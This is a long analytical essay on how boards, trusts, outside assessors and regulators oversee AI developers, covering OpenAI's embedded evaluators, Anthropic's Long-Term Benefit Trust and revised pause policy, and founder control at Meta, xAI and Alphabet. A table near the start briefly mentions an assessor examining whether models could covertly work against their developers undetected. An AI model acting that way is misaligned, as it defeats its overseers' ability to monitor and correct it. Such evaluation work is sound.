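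Directors have another reason to stay close to the staff. In November 2023 a staff revolt helped force the board to take Altman back. If the SSC ever blocks an important release, it will need support from at least some of the staff, and the safety researchers are the most likely to give it.

### What Altman promised outside evaluators, and what they got

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to its models, data and staff. A committee that depends on managers for information could use such an assessor as a second source. On 12 September Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

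On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, collected the main terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
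| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that run only; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and fix faults | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

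OpenAI promised the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and records from its monitoring systems. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying.

But these assessors have much less access than an employee does. According to Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the October dismissals, few employees are likely to report bad news this way.

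Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI also often approves the members of the research teams and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. In response to criticism, OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

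Publication terms have improved, at least for Apollo. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement in June. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

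Under the November terms, OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers and directors would at least know what to look into.

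In their October letter, the dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI kept METR but gave it a narrow task. The dismissals probably didn't cause this. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, evaluators were already negotiating over small improvements in access that sounded "not even close" to what Altman had promised.

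All three now regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. As thezvi noted, OpenAI tied the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary pact it had signed in September, and did not mention the pledge. Altman made the pledge personally and in public, so if executives replaced it with weaker terms without telling the board, that was unilateral drift. The terms could still be a slow start, since OpenAI describes them as a first phase.

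An assessor that checked whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules would be the most useful to the SSC, but thezvi pointed out that none of the four has that task. The closest is Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, in which OpenAI intends to share how test results inform its decisions to release models.

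## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, its board and its revised pause commitment

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust ("the Trust" below) consists of outside trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who, on paper, elect a majority of its board. OpenAI instead gave a committee of directors the power to hold back a model. Anthropic's trustees probably could not stop a determined chief executive, because the founders have a say over the deciding seat. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise, which was to pause development if its safeguards fell short. It appears to have followed its own procedure in doing so.

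Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported that the company and some existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of stock, and that Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion by the end of that day. Its prospectus, filed publicly with the US securities regulator in late October, sets out who holds which votes.

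### The trustees and their single share

Anthropic created the Trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company changed its charter to add Class T stock, which only the Trust may hold. The number of directors the Trust could elect would rise as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority within four years. Class T is now a single share. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, it pays nothing and the trustees can't sell it, so they neither gain nor lose when Anthropic's value changes.

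The Trust is meant to have five trustees. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, are also trustees. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported in October 2026 that the physicist Christopher Stubbs had joined them. None of these four is known mainly for work on AI. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. In 2023 the trustees included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, as TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* noted. He now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

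The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks but have no direct authority over those leaders. In 2023 a company spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the prospectus either. The trustees can only choose directors, who would then decide whether to act.

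TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could happen. She is right about the law, since a majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive of any ordinary Delaware company. A surprise dismissal would be harder at Anthropic, though, because the chief executive and his sister are both directors.

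The Trust also took a long time to gain a board majority. In late 2023 it elected one director out of five. Under Anthropic's charter, it was due a majority by May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised $7 billion in the year to mid-2024, so the Trust was probably entitled to a majority some time in 2025. But Anthropic did not announce that Trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority of the Board" until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, became a director. The policy revision of February 2026 therefore probably went to a board on which the Trust's directors were still a minority.

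### The founders' 50.1 per cent

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate votes from money to an unusual degree. NDTV Profit and thezvi describe them as follows.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
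| T | The Trust | Election and removal of Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain special matters | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon, and a charitable fund | Generally none | Yes |

Class F is also a single share. It keeps its 50.1 per cent of the vote however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues, so the founders would win even if every public investor voted against them. They own only about 10 per cent of the company's equity, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Class F carries no vote in the election of Class T directors, so the founders cannot use it to vote down the Trust's candidates.

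The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote, so any four of them decide how to use the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. This is some protection against drift by one person, because four of Dario Amodei's co-founders could refuse to re-elect him as a director. Other shareholders could not outvote a chief executive who held supervoting shares of his own. But the seven have worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group, so they seem more likely to settle a dispute over a release among themselves than to vote one of them off the board.

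The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings of 241 to 245 million Class A shares for each founder, some of them as options. At the offer price of $83, that is roughly $20 billion each. If a halted release cut the share price by a tenth, each founder's holding would fall by about $2 billion, while the trustees would lose nothing. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, so only about $400 million of each founder's loss would come out of what they intend to keep.

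The founders' control should eventually end. According to a Reuters report on a draft of the filing, carried by The Straits Times as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the Class F votes start to lapse once two or fewer co-founders or their successors remain. thezvi expects this to happen well after the period when Anthropic anticipates the most dangerous developments in AI.

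### Who fills the seventh seat

The board has seven seats, and press accounts disagree about who fills one of them. Reuters reported in September that Class F and Class A shareholders together would elect three directors (the two Amodeis and one other) and that the Trust would elect the other four. After Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus, the Associated Press reported that the Trust elects only three directors by itself. The Trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the AP expected the founders to control.

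The Associated Press version is probably right. It is later and more specific, and thezvi, who worked through the filing itself, also called one of the Class T seats "trickier" than the others. The two accounts are compatible, because the seventh seat can formally be a Class T seat while a committee dominated by founders has a veto over who sits in it. That would explain why Reuters counted four and why Anthropic describes the Class T directors as a majority.

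If a board seat became vacant, the trustees could nominate a safety researcher whom the founders consider too cautious, and the committee could reject her. The founders couldn't install their own candidate either, because only the Trust can nominate one. The two sides would therefore have to agree on someone, and neither could remove that director alone.

### Trustees against the chief executive: a worked example

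Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in ten days. The trustees have read the evidence on its safeguards, think it is inadequate, and want the release stopped, but Dario Amodei disagrees.

The trustees can tell him so, but he is free to go ahead. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the Trust cannot determine the everyday decisions of the directors or of management. The trustees would therefore have to go to the directors, who can order a halt by majority vote, which takes four votes if all seven are present.

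| Directors | Who puts them there | Likely vote on a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Dario and Daniela Amodei | Class F and Class A shareholders | Against |
| One other director | Class F and Class A shareholders | Probably against |
| Three directors | The Trust alone | Probably in favour |
| The seventh director | The Trust nominates, and the nominating committee must consent | Unknown |

The trustees need the support of the seventh director and all three of their own, but they can't instruct any of them. Directors owe their duties to the company, and public benefit corporation law requires them to balance shareholders' interests with the company's mission. A director the Trust elected may therefore honestly conclude that the model is safe enough.

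If one of the three directors sides with Amodei, the trustees can replace her. The Delaware Code lets shareholders act by written consent, without a meeting, unless the company's certificate of incorporation forbids it. The Trust is the only holder of Class T stock, so if Anthropic's certificate allows this, the formal step could take as little as a day. Finding a qualified person willing to join the board of a trillion-dollar company during a fight would take much longer, probably weeks. The new director would then need time to study the evidence, or she would invite the criticism WilmerHale made of OpenAI's old board, that it acted too hastily. Unless the trustees have candidates ready, Anthropic will release the model before they finish.

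Replacing directors also gets them only three votes. They can't remove the seventh director without the nominating committee. If that director votes with the Amodeis, the motion fails four to three. If he abstains, the vote is tied at three to three, which is not a majority, so the motion still fails and the release goes ahead.

A small rule change, requiring the board's approval before Anthropic releases a model, would reverse that last result. The chief executive would then need four votes, so three directors and one abstention would be enough to block a release. This would give the Trust an effective veto whenever the seventh director was unsure, without changing how directors are elected.

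Dismissing Amodei as chief executive would take the same four votes, but he would remain a director because shareholders elect him to that seat and the founders hold most of the shareholder votes. According to The Straits Times, a founder can lose his place in Founder LLC if he quits, dies, sells too many shares or is removed for "cause". Losing an argument about a model's safeguards is unlikely to count as cause, so he might also keep his share of the founders' vote.

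The trustees' most effective tool may be publicity, which requires no votes. If Bernanke announced that Anthropic was about to release a model against the Trust's advice, investors, customers and regulators would soon know. But this would be hard to do twice, and the trustees may have agreed to keep what they learn confidential.

Removing directors may become slower once the founders have gone. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, explains that the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Under Delaware law, shareholders can remove such directors only for cause, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Companies once adopted staggered boards to fend off hostile takeovers, but the same protection would hinder trustees who wanted to change Anthropic's board quickly, unless its certificate makes an exception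 for the Trust.

### Controlled-company status and the safety and risk committee

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors choose its board candidates, but it exempts controlled companies, in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust can elect a majority of the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating and corporate governance committee.

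Anthropic is exempt from the independence rule because independent trustees control the board. Oddly, it uses the exemption to give a founder, Daniela Amodei, a place on the committee that must approve the seventh director. Without the exemption, independent directors would make up that committee, and the trustees would have a better chance of getting a sceptical candidate approved. Anthropic could voluntarily give up the exemption, or keep her on the committee and have her abstain from the vote on the seventh director.

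The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Neither works for Anthropic, which makes the committee more independent than OpenAI's was in its first months, when Altman sat on it. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic, so he knows an industry in which companies can't sell a product until a regulator has examined the evidence. That experience may be useful on the committee, though it won't help him judge whether a model is concealing its reasoning.

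The Standard lists the committee's members but not its powers. The board sets those powers and can ordinarily take them back. OpenAI's committee has some protection against this because its powers rest partly on terms that OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general, who supervise charities. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had the same opportunity to bargain with it.

A committee of two also has no third member to break a tie. If Liddell wanted to delay a model and Narasimhan didn't, the question would go back to the seven directors, where the trustees' side starts with three votes.

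### Whether shareholders can amend the Trust away

Critics had earlier objected that shareholders could abolish the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the Trust's designers, describes three ways to amend the Trust's terms. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. Until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and directors could agree on one. A supermajority of shareholders could also change the terms without the trustees' consent.

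The designers defended this last route as a failsafe for shareholders in case the trustees used their power badly. They also made the required supermajority grow over time, reasoning that the commitment should become harder to change as the company's technology became more powerful. The online essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cited the same clause as a reason to doubt that the trustees had any real power. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a law paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's. According to Fortune, the key difference was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust.

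The objection was serious while Anthropic was private. Trustees have reason not to annoy investors who can outvote them. The designers answered that a supermajority is hard to assemble, but this answer is weaker when a few large investors own much of the stock and would all lose from the same decision.

The new share structure has largely removed the danger from outside investors. Google and Amazon receive Class N shares, which generally have no votes. Class A shareholders, including the founders, together hold 49.9 per cent of the general vote. If the Class F share counts in a vote to amend the Trust, outside shareholders can't reach a simple majority without the founders, let alone a supermajority.

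But by thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Employees vote on such special matters through Class E, which gives them votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. So the power to override the trustees has moved from investors to the founders who run the company and its employees, the people the trustees are supposed to check.

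Giving this power to employees could easily be worse for restraining executives than giving it to investors. Investors would act against the Trust to protect their returns, but they would have to organise across dozens of funds, while the founders need to persuade only their own staff. OpenAI's employees had to petition and threaten to resign to help bring Altman back, whereas Anthropic's would apparently have a formal vote. Because the vote is linked to charitable pledges, employees who have given up the most money would have the most weight. They might be the hardest to persuade to support a dangerous release, but they might also trust the founders most.

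### The pause commitment and its replacement

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, sorting models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with stricter safeguards than the one before. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the company as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. The essay compares the idea to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Employees evidently took the policy seriously, as one longtime critic recalls hearing from them more than a dozen times that it "binds them to a mast".

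Even the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary commercial competition fell far short of that standard.

Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, decided whether a model could go ahead and told the board and the trustees their decision before proceeding. They also proposed changes to the policy, which the board had to approve after consulting the Trust. The trustees could object to these changes but could not veto them.

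The same version let employees report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to tell the board promptly about any that posed a material risk of catastrophe. Anthropic promised to protect employees who made reports from retaliation and to create a way to take complaints about the officer himself to a director. These provisions are sensible and better than anything in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* for getting bad news to the board. But the choice of officer weakened them, because an employee who thought the founders were cutting corners had to report it to a founder first. Anthropic gave the job to Sam McCandlish and then, in October 2024, to Jared Kaplan, both co-founders and now members of Founder LLC.

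Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company replaced fixed conditions with a policy built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe its planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

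Suppose Anthropic has a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, its safeguards need another four months of work, and a rival is two months behind. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to wait. Version 3.0 allows it to continue unless Anthropic itself considers two months a significant lead.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful developer may not make anyone safer. If its competitors continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that stopped loses its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. Anthropic also argued that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone, because meeting them would probably require help from governments. The company still reasons this way. thezvi reads the prospectus as a refusal to slow down alone, with Anthropic willing to admit embedded assessors by itself but wanting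 any slower pace to apply across the industry.

### A sound update, or a retreat with the board's approval

In the terms used for OpenAI's decisions, this was an authorised revision. Anthropic's rules allowed the board to change the policy, and the company published the new version under its own name. Nothing public suggests that executives bypassed the board by hiding the change or by acting on it before the directors had approved it.

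There is also a good case for the substance of the change. By 2026, nobody at the company may have intended to keep the old promise, and a false promise is worse than none because governments and the public plan around it. The old promise also put the wrong kind of pressure on the people who test models, as Schuett had warned. If a bad result no longer stops the company, testers can report it more freely, and the Risk Reports could be more honest than the old evaluations.

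The case against the revision is that a promise of this kind has only one purpose, to bind the company when stopping is expensive. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have competitors, and it wrote an exception for a rogue state on the brink of causing a catastrophe but not for a rival two months behind. As the time when stopping would be expensive came closer, the company removed the promise. The new condition will rarely apply because leading developers overtake each other every few months, and the executives who judge whether Anthropic's lead is significant are the ones who want to proceed.

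Anthropic had also dropped a safety commitment before the 2026 revision. Its 2023 policy committed it to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025 without having fully done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. But that policy lacked the detailed warning-sign evaluations originally promised. The dropped commitment was harder to notice than the 2026 revision, because Anthropic's main list of policy changes didn't mention it, though a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

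Both readings are largely correct, since the revision was honest and procedurally sound but was also a retreat from the earlier commitment. Board approval prevents executives from abandoning a commitment secretly or alone, but it can't preserve one that the directors no longer want. In February 2026 the directors included the chief executive and the president. The Trust was created for situations in which commercial pressure and the mission conflict, but it had only the right to be consulted on this question. The revision may also have reduced what the law requires of Anthropic, since California's statute requires developers to follow whatever framework they publish.

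The pressures that led to the change have grown since. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, Anthropic must pay $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon for computing "regardless of actual usage", so a long pause in training would leave it paying for machines it had little use for. The prospectus, in thezvi's summary, also presents AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. But the company can afford to delay a model, since it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised another $79 billion from the listing. The prospectus also disclosed that it might delay one, which makes it harder for investors to complain if it does.

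On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He attached no condition about competitors, so taken literally the promise is stronger than the policy his board had approved nine months earlier. But it is only a chief executive's statement, and he can withdraw it without asking anyone. If he means it, he could ask the board to restore the promise to the policy and to require the Trust's consent before removing it.

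## Meta, xAI and Google: oversight where founders hold the votes

Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold a majority of the votes, but four of them have to agree before they can use it. Mark Zuckerberg can use his majority at Meta without anyone's agreement, and so can Elon Musk at SpaceX, which bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority.

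| Company | Founder | Share of votes | Share of equity | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | About 13.5% | The board |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | 85.1% before its listing | About 42% | Holders of Class B shares, mainly Musk |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 53% | About 11% | The board |

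### What a board can do when the founder disagrees

Nearly all of Zuckerberg's votes come from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). Meta's executives serve at the board's discretion, so its eleven independent directors could legally dismiss him as chief executive. He could then elect a new board using only his own shares, and that board could reinstate him. Altman, by contrast, needed the support of Microsoft and more than 700 employees to get his job back at OpenAI.

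Meta's directors stand for election every year, so the founder can easily replace them while he controls the votes. If the Class B shares ever lose their voting majority, ending his control, the board will switch to staggered three-year terms, which will make directors hard to replace.

SpaceX's directors can't dismiss Musk. Fortune (2026) reported that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. He holds 93.6 per cent of those shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*. Investors who objected to the arrangement wrote that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to be removed. They put his control at 79 per cent of the votes, while Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gives 85.1 per cent, and either figure is enough for him to win any vote.

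Alphabet's board has more room to act. Neither of the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, has a majority of the votes alone, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has no controlling stake to protect him. If Page and Brin disagreed about a decision, other shareholders would settle it. In a proposal reproduced in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, some shareholders asked the board to move to one vote per share within seven years or another period that it could justify.

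Most disagreements with a founder never reach a vote, because a director who loses an argument can leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2020 that Kenneth Chenault, a former chief executive of American Express, had left Facebook's board after disagreeing with Zuckerberg about governance and political speech.

Outside shareholders would not necessarily supervise AI more strictly if they had the votes. In May 2026 a proposal on Meta's dual-class shares won 26.5 per cent of the votes, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes were in favour. But a proposal for a report on how Meta oversees its use of data for AI won only 10.2 per cent, and one for a data protection assessment of its chatbots won 6.6 per cent. Most outside shareholders must have voted against both, so although they objected to Zuckerberg's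 control, they apparently did not object to what he was doing with AI.

### The privacy committee that a regulator designed

Meta is the best test of whether an outside authority can impose an effective check on a controlling founder. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, settled charges that it had misled users about privacy. The charges were brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. In March 2018 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating whether Facebook had broken that settlement, shortly after the press reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new FTC order, which took effect in 2020.

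The commissioners who approved the order did not want to rely on any single person to report a violation. Their majority statement describes five overlapping "channels of compliance" (FTC, 2019), four of which matter most here.

The order required the board to have a privacy committee. Its members must be independent directors with experience of privacy and compliance, and a nominating committee of independent directors chooses them. The company also had to change its charter so that members could not be removed for good-faith work on the committee. Removing a member without cause takes a supermajority, according to an FTC fact sheet. Zuckerberg's 60.8 per cent is enough to win an ordinary shareholder vote but would fall short of two-thirds.

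Facebook also had to appoint compliance officers to run its privacy programme. The committee approves them and only the committee can remove them, according to the FTC's announcement of the order. Zuckerberg therefore can't dismiss a compliance officer for reporting problems to the directors.

Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each independently certify to the FTC every quarter that the company is following the privacy programme, and every year that it complies with the order as a whole. Anyone who certifies falsely faces civil and criminal penalties. The provision is unusual because the risk of prosecution gives the chief executive a strong interest in hearing about problems before he signs. Most governance rules give directors a right to information but leave the chief executive with little reason to want them to use it.

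An outside assessor reviews the privacy programme every two years. The committee oversees the choice of assessor and can remove the assessor only with the FTC's approval.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release but depends on managers for information. Meta's committee has good sources, because it controls the compliance officers' jobs and hears from the assessor, but it has no general power to stop a product. According to the FTC's fact sheet, its task is to review "all material privacy issues and decisions". Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter*, which governed the committee until 2025, left privacy with management unless the charter, the order or another law specifically required the committee's approval.

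Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that the settlement left the company's structure and financial incentives essentially unchanged. The annual elections give his objection some force. The charter makes it hard to remove a committee member during her term, but Zuckerberg can vote for someone else the following May. The main obstacle to replacing her this way is the nominating committee, since Meta's board cannot put forward a candidate the committee has not recommended, but Zuckerberg's votes also elect that committee's members.

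Peggy Alford, eBay's finance chief, chairs Meta's nominating committee. From 2017 to 2019 she was finance chief and head of operations at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy Zuckerberg runs with his wife. In May 2026 she also joined the committee that oversees privacy. Only the nominating committee can recommend appointing or removing that committee's members. Meta's board considers her independent, as Nasdaq's rules allow. A Delaware judge deciding whether she could impartially consider suing Zuckerberg might examine her work for his philanthropy more closely, just as the state's chief justice scrutinized the ties of a Blue Bell director who owed his career to the chief executive's family.

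In June 2025 Meta's board also closed its privacy and product compliance committee and moved the work to a new audit and privacy committee. Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) makes the new committee responsible for overseeing financial reporting, the audit of the accounts, general compliance and the privacy programme. Meta's 2026 proxy also lists tax, cybersecurity, generative AI, young people's well-being and environmental policy. In 2019 the FTC had described a committee with privacy as its "sole focus".

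The merger has some advantages. The new committee oversees internal audit, so the directors responsible for privacy can now direct the company's own investigators. It also met five times in the second half of 2025, while the old privacy committee met three times in the first half. But each meeting has to cover far more. Three directors with other jobs or board seats now supervise both the accounts of a company with $201 billion in revenue and everything the FTC wanted them to watch.

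### What happened after the order

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the new order and proposed to tighten it. The assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The FTC also alleged that Meta had misrepresented Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children, in breach of the 2012 order and federal children's privacy law. Parents were supposed to approve everyone their children could talk to, but a flaw had let some children join group chats with strangers. Most of that happened before the privacy committee existed, so it is poor evidence against the committee. The assessor's findings are better evidence, but they are mixed. An outsider with access found the weaknesses and the regulator learned of them, as the commissioners had intended, but the committee had not got the company to fix them in time.

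The FTC's proposal would have barred Meta from launching any new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. This requirement was much stronger than anything in the 2019 order. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and sued to block the proceedings.

In a September 2025 lawsuit, Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, that he had warned senior managers, including Zuckerberg, and that the company had retaliated against him. Meta denies this and says he performed poorly. If he is right, the warnings reached the chief executive, who signs the certifications, and the important question is whether they also reached the committee.

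Shareholders had meanwhile sued the directors in Delaware. One of them filed the first complaint in April 2018, a month after the FTC confirmed its investigation, according to Meta's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The shareholders accused the directors of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations. They also alleged that the board had agreed to the $5 billion penalty to keep the FTC from holding Zuckerberg personally liable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The second claim is more serious for a founder-controlled company because, if true, the directors would have spent the shareholders' money to protect the person they were meant to supervise. The directors deny it, and Zuckerberg also denies a claim that he sold shares on inside information.

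The trial, which began on 16 July 2025, was the first on an oversight claim under the *Caremark* doctrine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The parties settled after one day, so Zuckerberg did not have to testify. The defendants agreed that Meta would receive $190 million, Reuters' reporter Hals wrote, although the shareholders had once sought $8 billion. Insurers will pay the settlement.

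 The sum equals about eight hours of Meta's revenue in 2025, and no court ruled on whether anyone had breached a duty.

Hals reported that, as part of the settlement, the board also agreed to new policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and protection for whistleblowers. Under Meta's *Exhibit A Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025), employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and a board committee will receive a quarterly summary of all privacy problems identified through the company's hotline. These changes may matter more than the settlement money because they would give an engineer with Baig's concerns a route to the directors, although managers would still write the summary.

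In August 2025, a month after the trial ended, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It permitted them to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations, and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

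According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta's normal approval process had worked as designed and produced these rules, without a reckless manager evading review. Meta had told the public that it protected children, so if executives adopted the rules without telling the committee, this was unilateral drift. Nothing Reuters published shows that the directors had seen the document.

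A year later Meta settled a federal lawsuit in which states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding what it knew. The parties reached agreement a few days into the trial (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections*). Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, according to *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026). Spread over ten years, that is less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. Meta denies the allegations.

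The states took a different approach from the FTC's and set requirements for the products, such as a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 that only a parent can lift. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), they also required an independent auditor who has "expansive access to information and resources" and can speak directly to the attorneys general. The auditor therefore doesn't depend on directors whom Zuckerberg can replace.

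The states also addressed the problem of competitors, which Anthropic gave as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the default limit for Meta's young users falls to one hour and Meta pays more. Meta thus committed to a minimum and agreed to go further if its rivals do. An AI developer could similarly commit to minimum safeguards and promise stronger ones if its rivals adopt them too.

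### Whether the privacy model reached AI

Since June 2025, Meta's audit and privacy committee has had formal responsibility for overseeing product compliance for generative AI. Meta's board cited that oversight when it urged shareholders to reject the proposals on AI in May 2026.

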